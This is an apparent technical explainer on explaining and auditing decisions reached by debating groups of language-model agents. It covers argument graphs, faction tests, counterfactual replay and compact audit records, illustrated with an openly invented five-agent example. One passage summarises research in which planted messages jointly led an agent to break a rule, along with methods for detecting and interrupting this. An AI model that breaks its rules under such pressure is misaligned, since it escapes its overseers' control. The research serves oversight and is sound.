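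The researchers checked the simulated clauses against the real 2019 coalition agreement. The real agreement lacked 75.4% of the clauses that appeared in neither the manifestos nor the opening positions, compared with 47.2% of the intact manifesto clauses. This suggests that traceable clauses are more realistic, but it doesn't show that the model credited the right party. The researchers did not have human experts check the labels.

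The approach would suit a written justification or a structured record of the five-agent decision. The clause "the source does not support the claim" comes from D. "The applicant should correct both the source and the arithmetic" combines points from D and E. If the justification also includes the late arrival of the claim as a reason, but no agent mentioned it, the analyst has found a reason that played no part in the recorded debate.

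### Decisions computed from an argument graph

With the methods so far, a developer looks for the reasons behind a decision after the group has made it. A developer can instead have the agents supply arguments and have a program compute the decision from them. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 framework, the arguments are the vertices of a graph, and each edge means that one argument attacks another.

One standard way to evaluate the graph starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts those whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and no accepted argument attacks either one, both stay undecided, so the developer needs a rule for such cases.

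Suppose A argues that the claim meets both conditions and deserves approval. D's objection about the source and E's objection about the arithmetic both attack this argument. Nothing attacks the objections, so the program accepts both and rejects A's argument, and the group therefore rejects the claim. If A then shows that an appendix to the source does support the claim, this reply defeats D's objection. The group still rejects the claim, but now only because of E's objection.

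The analyst can verify this by deleting E's objection and recomputing the decision, which changes to approval. The test is exact and requires no new debates, because the program always gives the same result for the same graph. An explanation that follows the program's steps is faithful to the computation by construction.

Other versions give arguments strengths instead of accepting or rejecting them. Under the DF-QuAD rule, the final strength of an argument with attackers but no supporters is its starting strength multiplied by one minus the strength of each attacker. If A's argument starts at 0.5, D's objection has a strength of 0.6 and E's has a strength of 0.4, A's argument ends at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Without D's objection it would end at 0.30, and without E's at 0.20. D's objection therefore has the larger effect, although either one alone would weaken A's case.

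The guarantee covers only the calculation. If a language model writes the arguments, decides which ones attack each other and assigns their strengths, the analyst still has to explain those judgments. The decision also has to be calculated from the graph. If the agents vote and someone draws the graph afterwards, the program may reach the same result for reasons unrelated to the votes.

Using a graph can also change the outcome. When only A, D and E take part and vote on the two premises, they reject each objection by two to one, so the group approves the claim. With the graph, the group rejects the claim if any objection remains unanswered, however few agents share it. Both rules produce a consistent set of reasons, but the developer has to choose between them before the debate, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the rule that gives the decision they want.

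## Checking an attribution before relying on it

Suppose an analyst drafts an explanation of the five-agent decision, saying that C, D and E formed a faction, that D's objection to the source turned the group against the claim, and that C's switch in round 1 was the turning point. Any of these three statements could be wrong even if the other two are right.

An explanation can fit the trace without being true. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it didn't correct for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in AI research, where several common methods produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

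Five tests guard against such mistakes. The analyst should decide what result counts as a pass before running each test. All the test results for agents A to E are invented, and reruns of their debate start from the recorded round-0 answers.

### Recovering planted factions

The analyst first tests the method on debates whose factions they already know. They can plant a faction by giving three randomly chosen agents the same private reason to reject a claim, then apply the method without using that information. They also need control debates with no planted faction. The method passes if it usually finds the planted faction and rarely reports one in the controls.

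This check requires a rule for when to report no factions. For the agreement graph, the analyst might report factions only if the share of edge weight inside the groups is at least 10 percentage points above the expected share. The recorded debate meets this condition because its share is 72% and the expected share is 58%. Suppose the method finds the exact faction in 31 of 40 planted debates and reports a faction in 4 of 40 controls. It passes the check, though planted factions may be easier to find than natural ones.

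Planting a known behavior can also test other measures. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, instructed agents to misbehave in specific ways and checked whether the matching measure changed most. When one agent dominated, their score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, while the other three scores fell by 26% to 34%.

A method can pass one part of this test and fail another. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) planted messages that together led an agent to break a rule. Chidichimo's method, Collective Dependence Analysis (CDA), measures how much support for the action falls when each message is removed and how much support each message provides alone. It then tests combinations of up to eight shortlisted messages.

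On tasks that Chidichimo had not used to tune CDA, removing the messages it selected left violations in 8% of runs. But CDA identified exactly the planted messages in only 65% of cases where either of two messages was enough to cause a violation, and in 62% where both were necessary. It found the exact set in none of the four cases where three messages were all necessary. Removing just one of the three can prevent the violation, so preventing it doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

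Success on planted cases may not carry over to conversations that agents write themselves, either. GPT-6 Astra read the full transcripts and named the exact planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. When Chidichimo asked it for the smallest set of messages to remove, removing its choices left a violation rate of 4% in the planted conversations but 16% in those the agents had written themselves.

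### Comparing the result with chance

Five agents can split into two groups in 15 ways: five with one agent against four, and ten with two against three. If an analyst tested all 15 splits at the usual 5% level and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests overlap because they use the same votes, so the actual probability would probably be lower, but still well above 5%.

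Choosing one split in advance avoids this problem, but the small number of agents still limits the test. If C, D and E run on one model and A and B on another, there are only ten ways to assign the model labels, so a permutation test, which shuffles those labels, can't give a p-value below 0.1.

Running 1,000 random shuffles doesn't help, because about 100 of them will reproduce the real arrangement. A p-value below 0.05 requires more than 20 possible arrangements, so a single debate needs at least seven agents. Seven agents can split five to two in 21 ways and four to three in 35.

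With five agents, the analyst has to repeat the debate on different claims. If the expected split has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in each debate, it will appear in at least three of ten debates 7% of the time, and in at least four 1.3% of the time. These figures hold only if the analyst reassigns the models to the five places for each debate. Otherwise, another lasting difference between the places, such as their instructions, could produce the same split every time.

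The analyst also needs to know whether the debate created the faction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with a randomized one. For a debate, the analyst can make a similar comparison by rerunning it with the same agents, claim and number of rounds, but hiding the agents' messages from one another. Factions that come from shared input can still form in the rerun, which helps the analyst distinguish them from factions the debate created.

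| Factions found | 100 reruns of the debate | 100 runs without messages |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against C, D and E | 44 | 9 |
| A, B and C against D and E | 14 | 78 |
| None | 36 | 7 |
| Others | 6 | 6 |

The proposed faction passes this test because it appears 35 points more often when the agents can read one another's messages, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If it had also appeared in about 44 of the runs without messages, the analyst would have had no reason to attribute it to the debate.

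### Checking that the result is stable

The faction beats chance but appears in fewer than half of the reruns. In many others, B and C switch together, leaving A alone, and the method reports no factions. If the analyst required the same result in at least 80% of reruns, the claim that C, D and E formed a faction fails this check.

An attribution does not pass just because the debate can be reproduced exactly. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had five agents discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness from the software, so repeating a debate produced an identical transcript. They then ran 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios, all with the same meaning: the original, ten rephrasings and nine changes of formatting. The groups' preferences still moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation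 often changed.

The decisions were usually less sensitive to wording when the agents judged independently, which suggests that discussion amplified the differences. In separate experiments on commercial models, letting agents reuse only three earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

Commercial models' outputs can also vary when the wording stays the same. Shimao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and still found differences between repeated debates. In one scenario with five agents and no assigned roles, the average distance between runs grew at a rate that would double it in about 31 rounds when all the agents used the same model, and in about seven when they used different models.

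An analyst should therefore repeat the debate unchanged, and also with the claim reworded and the agents' messages in a different order. The analyst should also vary the choices made in the analysis. Suppose two embedding models group C's messages with D's and E's, but a third groups them with A's and B's. C's faction then depends on the choice of embedding model. Similarly, if the Koopman method reports a faction only when its 0.9 threshold is lowered slightly, that finding depends on the choice of threshold.

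### Predicting debates not used for the explanation

To test the claim about D's objection, the analyst can write down what it predicts for new debates. If C responds to D's objection in particular, C should switch when D objects to a claim's source, but not when E objects only to the arithmetic.

Suppose the analyst tries 40 new claims that C initially approves, 20 with an unreliable source and 20 with an arithmetic error. C switches on 14 of the claims with an unreliable source and 6 of those with an arithmetic error. The prediction that C switches only when the source is unreliable is right 28 times out of 40. Predicting that C never switches would be right only 20 times, so the attribution to D's objection passes. It would have failed if C had switched at the same rate in both groups, even a high one.

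Comparing a prediction with a simple alternative matters because some predictions are easy to get right. Khan and Dey's deadline of 24 rounds held in all 60 of the simulated debates they had kept for testing. But in 98% of those debates, the majority answer at round 8 matched the answer at the deadline. Stopping every debate after eight rounds would have been almost as accurate, and it would not have required calculating an eigenvalue.

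Predicting an outcome accurately doesn't establish its cause, even when the prediction is difficult. Chidichimo built an alarm that warned of rule violations before agents committed them. It caught 81% of violations, and 99% of its warnings were correct. The alarm relied partly on the probability that a model gave to the prohibited action. That probability can be high for different reasons, so the alarm's accuracy doesn't show that a particular message was responsible.

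### Replaying the debate with a change

The most direct test of an attribution is to change the named cause and see whether the decision changes. *Introspecter*, a framework presented at the ICML conference in 2026, supports this for debates through counterfactual replay. Users can mark suspected failure points in the trace and change an agent's state at an intermediate point. The framework then simulates the interactions that follow, so later agents can respond to the change.

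To test whether D's objection caused the rejection, the analyst restores the debate to the point just before the other agents read D's round-0 message. The analyst deletes the objection from that message, then lets the agents continue, deleting it from every later message too. The analyst repeats this many times.

The analyst should compare these runs with unchanged replays, not with the recorded decision. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which studies single agents that fail office tasks, calls the unchanged replay a placebo. It scores a proposed correction by the success rate after the correction minus the success rate when the agent's original action is replayed from the same state. Subtracting the replay rate removes successes that would have occurred without the correction. In the five-agent example, unchanged replays reject the claim 80% of the time. Without the placebo, the analyst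 would attribute the other 20% to whatever they had changed.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses the same approach for games played by language-model agents. It replays each game from a checkpoint with one speaker's language altered, and also runs unaltered controls because the model's answers vary between runs even at zero temperature. Both replays share all the model calls before the first altered speech, which reduces random differences between them.

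The other essential comparison is with a random change of the same size, because any deletion can disrupt a debate. In Chidichimo's planted conversations, removing the messages CDA selected reduced violations from 93% to 6%, while removing the same number of random messages reduced them only to 88%. The contrast was smaller in a scheduling task where agents had accepted a false claim about a colleague's travel. Removing the selected messages reduced false answers from 58% to 2%, while random removals reduced them to 41%. About 17 points of the 56-point drop could therefore have come from removing that many messages, regardless of which ones.

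In the five-agent debate, random pairs of agents are a poor comparison for D and E because seven of the ten possible pairs include at least one of them. The analyst should compare silencing D and E with silencing two of the other three agents.

| Change | Share of runs that reject the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Delete the source objection from every message | 54% |
| Delete other passages of the same length | 77% |
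| Silence D and E | 10% |
| Silence two of A, B and C | 82% |

Deleting the source objection has a 26-point effect, with a margin of error of about 13 points at 100 runs per condition. Deleting other passages has almost no effect, so the objection counts as a contributing cause. It was not necessary, because the group still rejects the claim in more than half of the runs without it. Silencing D and E has a much larger effect, probably because E's objection to the arithmetic can replace D's.

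The results also depend on which change the analyst makes. Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can work even if it isn't made where the failure began. If asking C to check the source again in round 2 reversed the decision, the original mistake could still have been in round 0.

### Whether there was one turning point

When a tiny change in a replay reverses the decision, the replay can appear to identify a turning point. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) studied how such changes spread. Five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B spent 20 rounds discussing three ways to finance universal health coverage. After each message, the agent that wrote it recorded its preferences among the options. The model always output its highest-scoring token, and the researchers first checked that unchanged replays reproduced the original tokens exactly.

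They then altered the model's internal state at a single token. When the scores of the best and second-best choices at that token were close, the text diverged within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). When the gap was large, it diverged in none of 2,560 trials.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued the debate after 15 of the divergences. The text remained different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or the final decision changed in only four, including three where the final decision changed. In 16 comparison runs with no alteration, the rest of the debate was identical to the original.

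The first difference between two transcripts often has no effect on the decision. Even if changing a message reverses the decision in one replay, that message may explain very little about the decision. A different word can redirect the discussion without giving any agent a reason to change its mind, and many other words might have had the same effect.

The 15 cases don't show how common this is, because the researchers selected them from divergences they had already produced. The alterations were artificial, and the continued debates came from one small model discussing one topic. Still, the cases show that a decision can depend on a detail that nobody would offer as an explanation.

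To test whether C's switch was the turning point, the analyst replaces C's round-1 message with one that maintains its approval, then lets C vote freely in round 2. Suppose the group still rejects the claim in 57% of runs. C's switch raised the rejection rate by 23 points, but deleting the source objection changes it by about as much. Neither clearly decided the debate, so the turning-point claim fails.

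### Why human agreement does not establish cause

A panel's judgment that the draft is convincing is a different kind of evidence. Pitre and colleagues compared their measures with human judgments of debates about city planning and politics. For each subject, three annotators read 60 pairs of debates and chose the one with the better discussion from each pair. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The combined measures matched the majority's choice in 70% to 75% of comparisons, while a language-model judge did so in 56% to 63%.

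These results suggest that the measures reflect what people consider good discussion. Some of the agreement may come from the instructions, because Pitre and colleagues told annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures count. The annotators also never saw what would have happened if an agent had said something else, so their choices couldn't show which message caused a decision.

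For questions with fixed options, the influence measure credits an agent whenever another agent adopts its previous answer. In the five-agent debate, D and E get credit for C's switch, and C, D and E get credit for B's. If all the messages get the same reasoning score, D and E each have 40% of the influence and C has 20%. Yet in the invented reruns, silencing D alone lowered the rejection rate by 30 points, while silencing E alone lowered it by 10. People reading the transcript might still agree that D and E were equally influential, because it looks that way.

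A correlation with correct answers has a similar weakness. When the initial majority was wrong, debates that scored high on Pitre and colleagues' measures reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those that scored low. But a group can recover from a wrong majority only if agents change their answers, and the engagement measure counts those changes. Easier questions might also lead to both better discussion and more corrected answers.

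### What the analyst can report

The five tests support only part of the draft. The analyst can report that the objections from D and E made rejection much more likely, and that D's objection to the source contributed about 26 percentage points, but should not report that C, D and E formed a faction or that C's switch was the turning point.

If no single change reverses the decision but several changes together do, the decision may have had several sufficient causes. In conversations that agents wrote themselves, Chidichimo classified 61% of the violations he could analyse as redundant, meaning that at least two messages were each sufficient alone. *ARGORA* (2026), which computes decisions from a graph of arguments, suggests that a decision can be robust when no single change reverses it. In such cases, "several sufficient objections" is a better explanation than the name of one agent.

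The analyst should decline to attribute the decision if unchanged reruns reach the recorded decision only about half the time and no change has a clear effect, if a random change works as well as the named one, or if there are too few runs to tell. Inconclusive results are common even in research designed to find causes. *DoVer*, a debugging method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, used targeted interventions to test hypotheses about why agents failed, and confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of them. When the cause is unclear, the analyst can still report the votes, the decision rule and the tests, and state that the tests did not identify a cause.

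## Compressing a debate into a record that can be audited

Even a well-tested attribution is of little use to an auditor who has no time to read the trace behind it. Five agents debating for three rounds produce 15 messages, each of which may run to several paragraphs. An organisation that makes hundreds of decisions this way needs a shorter record of each debate.

A shorter version of the trace can keep the decision, so that applying the voting rule to it gives the same outcome. It can also keep the evidence, meaning the facts and arguments the agents relied on, and let a person check the decision in a reasonable time. These aims often conflict. "Rejected, four to one" keeps the decision and almost nothing else. A zipped copy of the trace keeps all the evidence, but nobody can read it. A one-paragraph summary is easy to read, but it may leave out E's objection to the arithmetic.

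### Sending eight numbers instead of 32

Khan and Dey propose a way to shorten the agents' messages, separate from the operator they use to find factions. In their simulation, each message is a list of 32 numbers. They subtract the group's mean from the round-0 messages and find the principal directions, along which the messages differ most. Each agent then sends only its position along the top k directions. The receivers rebuild an approximate message from these k coordinates and update their beliefs as usual.

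Suppose each message in the five-agent example contains two scores, one for the claim's source and one for its arithmetic. Each score is 1 for sound, −1 for faulty and 0 if the agent doesn't mention it. The mean in round 0 is (0.4, 0.4). The messages differ most along the diagonal that runs from two low scores to two high ones. With k = 1, each agent sends only its position on that diagonal, which keeps 84% of the variation and loses the rest.

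| Agent | Original message | Rebuilt message |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| E | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The rebuilt messages still separate three approvals from two rejections. But D and E now have the same message, a mild doubt about both the source and the arithmetic, which neither of them expressed. The difference between their objections was in the other 16% of the variation.

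Khan and Dey ran 25 pairs of debates for each value of k. In each pair, one group used compressed messages and the other full ones, with the same random numbers. They measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between the two groups' final beliefs. It was 0.997 at k = 8 and about 0.98 at k = 2. In a separate comparison at k = 8, fidelity was 0.996 with the principal directions and 0.979 with randomly chosen ones.

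The principal directions are clearly better, but the high score for random ones suggests that the test is easy to pass. One reason may be that the simulated agents average their beliefs, so the group's mean could already be close to the outcome. The smallest k Khan and Dey tried was 1. A test with k = 0, in which receivers get only the mean, would show how much the coordinates add.

The simulation also favours compression because its agents, without noise, only mix their starting beliefs. Directions taken from round 0 can therefore describe every later round. In a real debate, an agent may raise a point in round 1 that nobody has mentioned before. If the point lies outside the directions in which the opening messages differed, the coordinates will omit it.

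### Nearly identical beliefs and opposite decisions

Decision fidelity is how closely the decision reached from compressed messages matches the one reached from full messages. Cosine similarity is a poor measure of it. If the full messages lead to a belief of 0.51 in approval and 0.49 in rejection, and the compressed ones reverse those values, the cosine between the beliefs is 0.9992, yet the decisions are opposite. At a cosine of 0.98, the score for k = 2, the belief in approval could be 0.55 from the full messages and 0.45 from the compressed ones.

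A low cosine can be just as misleading. Beliefs of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.40) both favour approval, but their cosine is only 0.86. Khan and Dey write that compression preserves the decision, although the agents in this experiment didn't choose among answers or vote. The paper reports no compression test on its question-answering task, the only one with a vote.

When agents answer partly at random, an analyst should compare how often the compressed and full debates each reject the claim, rather than count how often they end in the same decision. If the full debate rejects the claim in 80% of runs, two independent full runs agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A compression that always led to rejection would agree with the full debate 80% of the time, so it would score higher than a second full run. The analyst should compare rejection rates separately for debates with close votes, where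 a small loss is most likely to matter.

### Coordinates without a meaning

Khan and Dey also claim that the compressed messages are auditable because the agents communicate "in the coordinates of its explanation", meaning the operator's explanation. However, the coordinates of the messages and those of the explanation come from different calculations. Principal directions capture the largest differences among the opening messages, while the slow mode captures the disagreement that lasts longest. Agents may differ greatly at first about the source and resolve that in one round, while a smaller disagreement about the arithmetic persists.

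Even if the coordinates matched, an auditor could not interpret a score of −1.3 on coordinate 1 until someone established what coordinate 1 measures. The meaning is clear in the two-number example because we chose the scores, but a direction in a real embedding may combine a message's topic, tone and length. Khan and Dey did not assign meanings to their coordinates or ask anyone to interpret them, and their simulated beliefs contain no words from which to infer a meaning.

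To test the claim on real messages, one person can read the messages at both ends of a coordinate and write a label for it. A second person then uses the label to predict which of two unseen messages scores higher on that coordinate. If the second person is right only about half the time, the label is no better than guessing. The label would also have to work in other debates, because each group's opening messages produce new directions.

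### What a probability leaves out

Language-model agents and auditors both read text, so a practical record has to contain words or familiar quantities such as votes and probabilities. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, examine how much information such short messages lose. In their main example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. The agents can find out whether they match by telling each other the connector types, but not by exchanging these estimates.

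Chu and Shen call the unavoidable part of this loss the reporting loss. They score forecasts by logarithmic loss, which is −ln p if the forecast gave probability p to the actual outcome. The reporting loss is the lowest expected loss for a forecast made from the agents' probabilities, minus the lowest for a forecast made from all their evidence. For the connectors it is ln 2 − 0 ≈ 0.69, the largest possible for a question with two equally likely answers.

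One test of the idea used 60 made-up orders that also specified capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44 orders with each of three models. Forwarding the specifications to a final model gave the right answer for all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly correct probabilities, so better estimates would not have improved their results.

The agents' probabilities are sometimes enough to recover the answer. When three agents each had an independent sensor reading about the same machine, the correct formula recovered the exact answer from their probabilities alone. Information is lost when pieces of evidence matter only in combination.

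A debate record has the same weakness if it stores only votes or probabilities. D and E both give the claim a 10% chance of deserving approval, but those figures don't show that their objections differ. If someone later supplies a corrected source, an auditor can't tell whether it answers one objection or both.

### Complete records that readers misuse

Putting everything in the record doesn't guarantee that a reader will use it correctly. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a table of yes-or-no service decisions and another held the error code to look up. With 64 tokens for messages, sending as many table rows as would fit produced 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other could send just the relevant row, and all 100 answers were correct.

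For tables of up to 64 entries, a compact code removed the advantage of asking first, because the whole table fitted into the message. A coded table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. The message contained the whole table, and the same model answered all 25 correctly when it had eight times as much room to reason. The tasks were synthetic and used tidy facts, so the results may not hold for arguments in ordinary prose.

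Like the agent with the table, the writer of an audit record doesn't know what the auditor will ask. A practical solution is to keep the record short and have every entry point to a passage in the stored trace, so the auditor can look up details as questions arise.

### Facts that disappear as agents agree

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that agents' final messages omit much of what the agents started with, so a record built from those messages alone would be incomplete. They used GPT-5 to split each of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short, checkable facts, and to mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interpreted or judged the issue.

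Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned opinion. The agents then talked for three rounds in one of three layouts: all connected to each other, in a tree, or in a chain. After every round, a language model checked which facts still appeared in the messages. Almost all were present before the discussion. By the third round, the share of critical facts that appeared in any agent's message had fallen by 21.7 to 72.4 percentage points, depending on the model, topic and layout.

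Some of this loss comes from rewriting rather than discussion. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their views of the news stories for three rounds without reading one another's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts. With full discussion they lost 67.8%, so most of the loss depended on discussion. Wan and colleagues also report larger losses for individual agents, of 60.5 to 84.8 points. Those figures are harder to interpret because an agent's score falls when it adopts facts from its peers, even if it keeps all its own.

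The surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones, and a record made only of them could mislead even if every sentence in it were true. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the group would lead to a misleading account of the issue in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories, up from 31.0% and 33.9% after one round.

Wan and colleagues also tested the group on less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group got 19.2% of them wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to the lost facts, but the agents also began with partial information and assigned opinions, either of which could have caused them.

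Changing the agents helped only partly. Instructing them to be stubborn kept their opinions distinct but made little difference to how many critical facts the groups kept. Groups that combined GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 59.8% of critical facts, compared with 35.7% for groups of different GPT models. Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems keep a shared ledger of evidence and caveats, but they have not tested this.

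An auditor with the full trace can still find the missing facts in earlier messages, so the record should draw on every round. A summary of round 2 alone could easily omit E's arithmetic objection, which no other agent raised.

### A place for dissent

Reserving a place for minority views is one way to stop a summary from dropping them. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system in which four agents with different roles propose options, challenge them and score them. Every session ends with a "decision packet" containing the chosen option and its rationale, unresolved objections, a minority report, next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision. If the agents don't converge, as happened in 51% of sessions, a fixed procedure selects an option and the packet records that it did.

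In tests on 45 tasks, all packets were complete and 98% included a minority report. These percentages measure only whether the fields were present. The program always calls a function that writes the minority report, so a high rate is expected. The rate doesn't show that any agent held the reported view, or that meeting a reopening condition would change the decision.

A compulsory field may even create disagreement. Prakash observed that agents generated artificial tensions on routine problems with clear answers. Even with this format, the packets listed fewer risks and objections than a single agent's ordinary answer, averaging 4.3 risks and 3.8 objections compared with 10.5 and 7.3. An analyst should therefore check each minority report against the trace, and accept "none" as an entry when nobody dissented.

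The whole procedure uses too much compute to adopt just for its records. It used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent, and a language-model judge gave it a lower average quality score (8.24 against 8.84). It scored higher than a single agent only on tasks where each participant's perspective covered part of the answer, and there the difference was small (9.56 against 9.25). But an analyst can fill in the same fields after an ordinary debate, without using the rest of the system.

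### Reasons that produce the recorded position

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's position from its stored reasons, whereas a decision packet describes a decision already made. A language model extracts the arguments from each incoming message. For each argument, the program stores the claim, whether it supports or opposes the proposition, its strength from 0 to 1, its source and whether it is active. When two arguments on the same side are very similar, the program keeps only the stronger one active but stores the other for inspection.

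The position is then

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ), S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1.

Here pᵢ is 1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, and sᵢ is the argument's strength. The weight γᵢ takes one value for the agent's starting arguments and another for those it encounters later. S ranges from −1 for full opposition to 1 for full support.

Suppose agent C starts with two arguments for approval, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and a weight of 0.5. It then reads D's objection, with a strength of 0.9, and E's, with a strength of 0.5, both with a weight of 1.

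| Active arguments | C's position |
|---|---|
| C's own | +0.29 |
| C's own and D's | −0.02 |
| C's own and E's | +0.10 |
| C's own, D's and E's | −0.22 |

An auditor can repeat this calculation and see that C opposes the claim only if D's objection is active. The explanation is faithful by construction, as with an argument graph.

That guarantee is narrow because the program gives the agent its calculated position and tells it to write accordingly. The record therefore explains the rule, not what the language model would have concluded by itself. Yang and colleagues state this limit clearly. The models that supply the extracted arguments and their strengths can also make mistakes, and merging similar arguments can hide differences, as it can in a tree of reasoning steps. All the experiments were discussions between two agents, so a record for five agents would need further work.

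The rule also explains little of how people change their minds. Yang and colleagues replayed the arguments that 2,495 participants had received in online discussions. The rule's typical error in predicting final opinions was 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.489 for predicting that nobody would change. An organisation that adopts the system should therefore be able to defend its choice of rule for its agents.

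### Private answers and public messages

In some debates, an agent gives two answers in the same round, and a record that stores only one can misrepresent what happened. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which each agent first gives a private answer and a confidence score. The most confident agent then writes a public message for the others. In 4,181 debates about olympiad mathematics, the public answer differed from the private one in 20.4% of the cases where both were readable.

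The record needs both the private answers, which show why an agent got to speak, and the public messages, because in about a fifth of cases the private answers don't show what the others read. It should also include how accurate the agents' confidence scores have been, so that an auditor doesn't read "79% confident" as a 79% chance of being right. The agents' average stated confidence was 79%, but only 52% of their private answers were correct.

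Jiang and colleagues propose a "trace-audit card" that reports three things separately: whether the system chose a good speaker, whether its confidence scores matched its accuracy, and whether the speaker kept its answer. The card describes how a system behaves over many debates. It would usefully complement the record of a single decision, which can't show whether the system's confidence scores are generally reliable.

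### When only the final text survives

Sometimes an organisation keeps neither the trace nor a record, and an auditor has only the final text the group produced. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, prepare for this by giving each agent a secret key that slightly changes its word choices. An auditor with the keys slides a window along the text and checks which agent's pattern best fits each section. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

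The method requires every agent to use its key from the start, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the pattern. If one agent rewrites the group's conclusions, the method may attribute them to that agent instead of those who supplied the arguments. Even a perfect result would identify only who wrote each passage. It could show that D wrote the sentence about the source, but not that the sentence persuaded C.

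### A record of the five-agent decision

For the running example, a short record could combine the votes, the reasons, the dissent and the results of the invented reruns.

| Entry | Content | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reject the claim, by four votes to one under majority rule | Final votes |
| Changes | Three to two for approval at first. C switched in round 1 and B in round 2. | Votes by round |
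| Objection to the source | The cited source does not support the claim. Raised by D, later repeated by C and B. | D, round 0; C, round 1; B, round 2 |
| Objection to the arithmetic | The calculation is wrong. Raised only by E. | E, round 0 |
| Dissent | A voted to approve because it found both the source and the arithmetic sound. | A, round 2 |
| Reruns | Of 100 unchanged reruns, 80 rejected the claim. This fell to 54 without the source objection and 10 with D and E silenced. | Rerun logs |
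| Reopen if | Someone shows that the source supports the claim and that the arithmetic is correct. Answering one objection may not be enough. | Both objections and the reruns |
| Not established | Whether B was persuaded or followed the majority | – |

The entries record that B and C both repeated D's objection, which anyone can verify. They omit the claim that B and C switched because of the source, which the reruns test. Without the last entry, a reader might take B's stated reason as the explanation for its vote.

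### How much the record can lose

The analyst can test the record by giving it to people who haven't seen the trace. Someone who has read the trace but not the record should write the questions, so that the questions don't simply follow the record's headings. Readers should be able to state the decision, explain the dissent and work out what would reverse the result. The analyst can remove entries to find the point at which readers can no longer do this.

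| Version of the record | Decision | Dissent | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes, answering both objections |
| Without the reruns and the reopening condition | Yes | Yes | Partly, since readers can't tell whether answering one objection would usually be enough |
| Also without E's objection | Yes | Yes | No, because readers would think that only the source mattered |
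| Votes only | Yes | Who dissented, but not why | No |
| "Rejected" | Yes | No | No |

Every version keeps the decision, so even the single-word version would pass a test that checked only the decision. The version without E's objection is the most dangerous because it gives a clear but wrong answer. A reader of that version would expect the group to approve the claim if the applicant supplied a better source, even though nobody would have answered the point about the arithmetic.

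The reopening condition is a prediction that the analyst can also test. The earlier reruns support it only indirectly, because silencing D and E is different from answering them. For a better test, the analyst can give all five agents a document that confirms both the source and the calculation, then rerun the debate. If the group still rejects the claim in most runs, the condition is wrong and the record needs correcting.

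Another test checks whether the reasons in the record support the decision. The analyst removes the decision, the votes and the reruns from the record and gives the remaining arguments on both sides to new agents. Their rejection rate is then compared with that of agents who read the full messages, also without the votes, so that neither group can copy the majority. If the full messages lead to rejection in 78 of 100 runs and the record leads to rejection in only 45, the record has lost something that mattered to the decision, even if human readers found it clear.

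None of these tests would catch a convincing but invented entry, because readers could recover a made-up dissent as easily as a real one. Someone therefore also has to compare each entry with the passage it cites.
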